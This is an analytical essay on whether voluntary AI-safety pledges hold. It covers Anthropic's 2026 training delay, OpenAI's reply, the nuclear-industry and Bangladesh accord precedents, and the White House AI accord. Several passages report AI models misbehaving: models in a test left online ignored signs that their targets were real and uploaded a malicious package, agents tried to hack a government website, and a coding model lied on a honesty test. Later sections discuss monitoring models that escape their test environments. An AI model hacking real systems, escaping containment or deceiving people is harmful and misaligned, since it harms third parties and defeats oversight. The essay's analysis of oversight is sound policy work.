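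*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, when it was about to sell shares to the public, first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then told them on 10 November that it had. It based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Still, investors got the clearer warning, perhaps because securities law punishes companies that mislead them.

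#### What Anthropic then had to do

Under version 3.4, a company that had just announced a dramatic acceleration of AI did not have to stop anything. Anthropic had committed to:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems
- assess Claude's behavior systematically
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
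- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent party.

Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished its work on finding ways around its safeguards, at least for the filters that block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's two promises about competitors probably didn't oblige it to delay either. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach the threshold. It also couldn't easily have shown that every competitor had strong safety measures, since OpenAI had just had to delay training over a security failure.

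Rivals would also have struggled to use Anthropic's announcement to trigger their own promises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This may well have been the responsible choice, but conditional promises depend on companies seeing each other's evidence, and in a race the most important evidence is often also the most useful to competitors.

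#### Critics and employees

The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers argued that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if rivals did not, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Amodei's essay of 30 November offers an answer to this kind of criticism, though not to the statement itself. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

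On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

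Anthropic's reply matters for the Seoul promise, which covers both developing and deploying a dangerous model. A company that kept such a model private and used it to build the next one would honor only the part about deployment, and outsiders would probably not know the model existed.

#### The delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that the company would wait longer if the work wasn't ready in January, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

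Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to become extremely capable, as Häggström supposes it might, the six waits would total only 84 days.

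The delay went beyond what Anthropic's policy seems to have required, just as the reported cryptography pause went beyond the companies' public promises. Concern for reputation may have influenced the decision, since the delay came days after the statement and the Axios report. But Anthropic had intended to start in November, so it may have made the decision before either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of training and was using its computers for something else. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Both are guesses, because nobody outside the company has published a check of its training schedule.

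Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a short pause does less harm than companies fear.

#### OpenAI's response

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay calling for shared safety standards. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles: companies should set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman did say the limits could rise over time.

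The principle about demonstrating safeguards is close to what OpenAI promised at Seoul two and a half years earlier. The main difference is that OpenAI now wants companies to share a standard instead of each writing its own. Altman had been moving in this direction for months. In September he backed independent auditors and shared standards while insisting that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In early November he told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model until they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026).

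Lotz's account of the essay includes proposals but no new delay to match Anthropic's. OpenAI had already delayed training in September, so it could reasonably say it had gone first. The two companies have slowed down at different times, each for its own reasons and by its own measure, and neither has promised to stay slow if the other does.

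## What makes a shared commitment hold, applied to the 2026 White House accord

Some competing companies have kept strict safety promises for years. American nuclear operators have done so since 1979, and clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh have done so since 2013. Both groups made their promises after a disaster, and both relied on more than good intentions to keep them.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

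In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors concluded that another accident at any plant might close them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other, and every operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to this shared risk.

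An INPO inspection works roughly like this:

1. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks on site and watches people work.
2. It compares what it sees with INPO's written standards and gives its findings to the company's chief executive, who has to answer with a plan.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
4. The industry's chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare.

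Executives hated to do badly in front of their peers. A bad grade could also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also made every reactor's owner, however careful, help pay for an accident at any other reactor once the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. In 1988, Congress raised the limit on this payment to $63 million per reactor.

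Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows both the influence and the limits of peer inspection. For much of the 1980s, INPO criticized how Philadelphia Electric ran the plant but didn't get the improvements it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company drew up a recovery plan. In January 1988, INPO's president bluntly told the company that its problems extended to senior management, and its two top executives left within months. The plant didn't restart until 1989.

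INPO had seen the problem years before the shutdown but couldn't close a reactor. Once the regulator had done so, the company could no longer ignore INPO. Peer inspection gave the industry much better information than a distant agency would have had, but Rees regards the regulator's power as essential to INPO's influence.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and only about one a year by the mid-1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Both INPO and the regulator also missed years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

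The public mostly can't check INPO's work because its plant reports are confidential. Operators probably speak more openly to inspectors as a result, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to use what it learns.

### The Bangladesh building-safety accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. About 220 brands eventually joined, and the accord covered some 1,600 factories.

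Brands had made voluntary promises about their suppliers for decades, but this agreement required much more. Independent engineers inspected each factory, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. A brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs, for example by lending them money or paying higher prices, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair heard disputes. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and ordinary courts could enforce the decision.

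The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had let suppliers miss their deadlines and hadn't helped them pay for repairs. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that they could hear the claims. One brand settled that December, and the other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it to fix more than 150 factories. By 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

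The settlements show that the promise could be enforced against a company that didn't want to keep it. No one can show the same for an AI pledge. But the second case took over a year to settle. That delay may be acceptable for a fire door, but an AI company could train and release several models in that time.

### The features that matter

The two coalitions had little in common except their structure:

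| Feature | Nuclear operators | Bangladesh accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A specific duty | Meet INPO's written standards and correct what inspectors find | Get listed repairs done by set dates or stop buying from the factory |
| A named judge of when the duty falls due | INPO's inspectors, with the federal regulator for a shutdown | The accord's chief inspector, then the committee and the arbitrators |
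| Verification | Regular visits by outsiders, with private reports | Independent engineers, with published reports |
| A cost for breach | Embarrassment, higher premiums and a possible shutdown | An award that courts can enforce |
| Members who suffer from each other's failures | Shared liability for accidents and a shared reputation | Several brands often used the same factory |
| A limited escape clause | Almost none | A promise to maintain orders lapsed if the business wasn't commercially viable, but the safety duties didn't |

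These features are much more useful together. An inspector can't report a breach if the duty is only to act "appropriately". A fine does nothing if nobody finds a violation. And members have little reason to report each other, or to pay for inspectors, unless a rival's failure will hurt them too.

Two cases aren't enough to prove that a coalition needs all six features. Both cases also followed a disaster that killed people or nearly closed an industry, and companies in that position may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The features explain fairly well how the coalitions got reluctant members to comply, but less well why the members agreed to be bound.

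### Why a good promise has a way out

The least obvious feature is the escape clause, which can strengthen a commitment by letting parties suspend their obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner explain why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that sign a trade agreement don't know how badly some domestic industry will want protection in five years. If the agreement has no exceptions, a government under extreme pressure will break it or leave, and a cautious one may never sign. An escape clause can keep a government in the agreement, provided that using it carries a penalty.

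Suppose keeping a promise costs a company 2 in a normal year and 20 in a crisis, and leaving the coalition for good would cost it 12. The price of using the escape clause determines what happens:

| Price of suspending the promise | Normal year | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | The company keeps the promise. | It leaves for good. |
| 1 | It suspends the promise. | It suspends the promise. |
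| 4 | It keeps the promise. | It suspends the promise, then comes back. |
| 15 | It keeps the promise. | It leaves for good. |

The penalty for using the clause works only if it is between 2 and 12. With a lower penalty, the company uses the clause every year, which makes the promise meaningless, and with a higher one it never uses the clause at all.

*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) found that countries able to use antidumping duties, the world trade system's main exception, were more likely to join the system, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. These countries may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result is evidence against the idea that every exception weakens an agreement.

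The exceptions for careless rivals in AI companies' safety frameworks are escape clauses that a company can use without giving up anything significant. A better clause might let a company end a pause early if it opened its evidence to an independent auditor, published its reasons and had to resume the pause after thirty days unless the auditor agreed that a rival was still racing. A company that really had seen a rival resume would accept the audit, but one looking for an excuse would have good reason to avoid it.

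### Whether stricter terms drive members away

Organizers usually reply that nobody would sign such a text. Bangladesh offers some evidence for this. Before the Rana Plaza collapse, unions had proposed a binding agreement that would take effect once four companies joined, but only two did. After the collapse, Gap and Walmart still refused to sign the Bangladesh accord, and Gap objected in particular to the legal liability. They and other North American companies set up a separate program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, under which unions couldn't take member companies to arbitration.

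But most brands accepted the strict version. About 220 companies joined the accord, while fewer than thirty joined the Alliance. When the accord's first term ended in 2018, about 190 brands signed up again. The American companies' fear of lawsuits at home explains the split better than a general dislike of strict terms.

The Alliance's results cast doubt on whether arbitration was essential. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018, about as good a record as the accord's. It also had most of the accord's features, including inspectors, published progress and members' ability to cut off a factory. It may also have benefited from the accord, because nobody wanted to run the program under which the next building collapsed. The comparison suggests that inspection and the loss of customers led to most of the repairs, while arbitration mattered mainly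 for the few brands that were slow to meet their commitments.

Strict terms drive away members who have little to lose by leaving. INPO, the nuclear operators' group, could be strict because a utility that left would have lost its insurance. The banks' climate alliance softened its promise and still collapsed. It may make more sense, then, to give members more to lose by leaving than to soften the promise.

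Companies have another way to avoid strict terms, which is to stay in and promise less. California's experience with AI safety frameworks shows how.

### Laws that stand behind published frameworks

Three laws now supply some of what the voluntary pledges lack. The details differ, but each starts from documents that the companies write themselves:

| Law | What it adds | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
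| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, explain important changes and report serious incidents to the state. | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
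| The EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks. The voluntary code gives them a way to show that they comply, and it generally expects outside evaluation. | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The American fines are small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's yearly revenue at close to $20 billion. At that rate, the company took in $1 million in less than half an hour. The European maximum fine would have been about $600 million.

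Gallagher also writes that Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, the California law that attached a penalty to these frameworks. It defines levels of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the legal framework, because it requires so little. A penalty for breaking commitments can give a company a reason to promise less if the law doesn't set a minimum for what it must promise.

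None of the three laws provides for a quick, independent ruling on a dispute before a launch. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable at hacking. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

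xAI ran into a clearer rule. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had done so 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Even a number doesn't bind a company that can decide afterwards which models it covers.

Dean Ball, a policy writer Gallagher quotes as a defender of SB 53, thinks the law is right not to set technical standards because the technology changes too fast for legislators. Gallagher partly agrees, but doesn't want the companies to write the standards either. She points to American accounting, where a private expert body writes the rules and a federal agency oversees that body. This arrangement seems like the best available model for AI audits, although accountants had decades to work out what a good audit looks like.

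The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose federal rules on safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress did that, safety frameworks and independent checks would depend much more on the accord that the White House sponsored six months later.

### How the White House accord came about

The accord followed several months in which AI models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulated hacking exercise, but had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the targets were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants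 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Nextgov, which covers government technology, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had tried to hack an Education Department website.

Although nobody had died, these incidents put the companies in a position similar to that of the nuclear operators, because a failure at one developer made people afraid of all of them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then had the idea for a joint text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and talked with him. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sent a draft around before the executives met Trump the following week, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang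 gathered support. Administration officials reportedly helped shape the wording too.

The result runs to fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of them. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave, including whether they hack or enter systems "in unintended ways"
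- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the signers say they are committed to the steps either way.

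The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies didn't sign, though both had signed the earlier White House and Seoul commitments. Like the American and British refusals to sign in Paris, this suggests that a weak text doesn't guarantee broad membership.

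### The accord measured against the six features

#### A specific duty

The accord is easier to check than most AI pledges in one respect, because whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee is a yes-or-no question. It is much less clear about what the auditor and the committee must do. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one developer intends its monitoring to catch every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, and another intends to catch half. An auditor could pass both, even if the second missed four attempts out of ten. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

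The text also doesn't require a company to stop anything. It says companies should fix problems, but not whether a model may go on sale in the meantime.

#### A judge of when the duty falls due

At first the accord had no dates at all. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out:

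| Date | What each company said it would do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies have dates by which they must set up their oversight systems, but nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish. Nobody is required to rule on whether a finding is serious enough to delay a launch either, so the company's own board makes that decision, the most important one.

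The administration does have a body to watch over the accord. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is one of its vice chairs. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting in court all year, so Anthropic may doubt that the force would judge it fairly. The Bangladesh accord avoided this problem by giving both sides equal votes under a neutral chair.

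#### Verification

An outside auditor is the accord's biggest advance on the Seoul commitments. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results or send them to the government. INPO's reports are private too, but its inspectors come from other companies, and a federal regulator also inspects the same plants.

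The accord and the later White House statement on deadlines describe the auditor's job differently. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. According to the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The difference could matter because an auditor assessing controls could report that the monitoring software worked as designed, while one monitoring model safety might have to report that the model was dangerous. If the contracts that companies sign in December are made public, they will show which job the companies had in mind.

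#### A cost for breach

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, but regulators could still act in some cases. California could fine a signer that wrote the four layers into its SB 53 framework and then dropped them. The Federal Trade Commission could act against false claims about an audit. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the commission's chairman in 2025, is another of the force's vice chairs.

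The government also has much stronger means of pressure. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that calls this use of the controls unprecedented. For an AI company, this is equivalent to the nuclear regulator's shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant. But the nuclear regulator follows published rules and has to give its reasons. An AI company can't tell in advance whether breaking the accord would lead to such a measure, or whether keeping it would offer any protection. That uncertainty gives companies more reason to please the government in general than to keep a particular promise.

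#### Members who suffer from each other's failures

The break-ins hurt the whole industry's reputation, and an AI disaster could lead to laws that none of the signers wants. In that sense the companies are hostages of each other. But they also compete for the same customers, so if OpenAI has to withdraw a model, Google can sell more of its own right away. A nuclear operator in Pennsylvania, by contrast, had little to gain when one in Ohio shut down.

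A shared insurance fund could change this. Suppose the six companies agreed to share the cost of serious damage caused by any member's model, beyond what that member's own insurance covered, with premiums based on audit results. Each would then want to know how careful the others were, and the auditor would work for people who stood to lose money from a lenient report. The companies would need help with antitrust law. They might also refuse to insure a rival they considered reckless, and the refusal would be some evidence about that rival's safety.

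#### A limited escape clause

The accord has no escape clause, and so far it has hardly needed one, because none of its duties is very demanding. The closest thing to one is the phrase "will aim to", which the White House used for the January board meetings. A company that misses that date can say it tried, and it faces no consequence and doesn't have to set a new date. If a later version required companies to delay dangerous models, it would need a proper escape clause, with a consequence for using it and a time limit.

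### The case for the accord and the case against it

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to". It went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. A law would have taken far longer, and the companies now have deadlines three and four months after they signed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord also appeals to the administration as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach Vance praised, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

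Amodei also called the accord a start, but he and Zuckerberg may not mean the same thing. Amodei has since proposed a law with required audits. When Zuckerberg says the accord isn't the only thing "we will ever do", he could mean more voluntary steps. The sentence about codifying the steps "over time" is compatible with both positions, and whether the two men disagree will become clear when Congress considers a bill.

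Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of incidents like the recent break-ins would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord can't have caused those parts.

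The critics are right about the accord's current text. But the Bangladesh brands had also failed for years to agree on anything strict, and a weak agreement is easier to strengthen if it has working inspectors. The strongest argument for the accord is that it puts auditors inside six companies, most of which had none. These auditors can find problems that the companies would have to answer for if anyone outside heard about them.

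### What each view predicts

The two deadlines will be an easy first test of the accord, and the first adverse audit will be a much harder one. For example, an auditor might tell one of the companies in March that a model twice got out of its test environment without setting off an alarm, when the company plans to launch the model in two weeks and a rival has just released a better one.

| View | The deadlines | The first adverse audit |
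| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledges mainly display unity | All six say they met the dates. Some rename an existing team, and the auditors' contracts are narrow and secret. | The company launches on time and decides that the controls had worked "as intended". The public hears nothing, or hears from a leak. |
| Pledges work through reputation | Companies meet the firm, public dates and are more likely to miss the one they only "aim" to meet. Critics quickly name anyone who is late. | The company delays the launch or fixes the problem first if it expects the finding to become public. A secret finding has less effect. |
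| Showing unity is useful in itself | The signers show each other what they have done, perhaps by agreeing on what auditors should check. | The company is more willing to delay, and to warn the others, if it expects rivals to hold back after a similar finding. It launches if it thinks they won't. |

Whether the companies meet the first deadline will reveal very little about the accord, although journalists will probably report the result in January and many readers will take it as a verdict. Suppose the chance that all six meet it is 95% under the display view and 90% under the reputation view. If they did, an observer evenly divided between the two views would move only to about 51% for display. Now suppose the chance that the company delays its launch after the adverse audit is 15% under the display view and 60% under the reputation view. If it delayed, the same observer should move from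 an even split to 80% for reputation. These numbers are made up, but any plausible ones would give the audit far more weight.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so comparing them with the six signers makes the deadlines a somewhat better test of whether it constrains anyone. If both hire outside auditors and set up board committees by February anyway, the accord probably didn't cause much of what the signers did. If only the signers do these things, that would be modest evidence of constraint, although they may have been readier to do them.

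People can learn little from the first adverse audit unless they know it happened. An auditor could make it known without revealing trade secrets by publishing only the number of serious findings at each company and how many days each finding stayed open.
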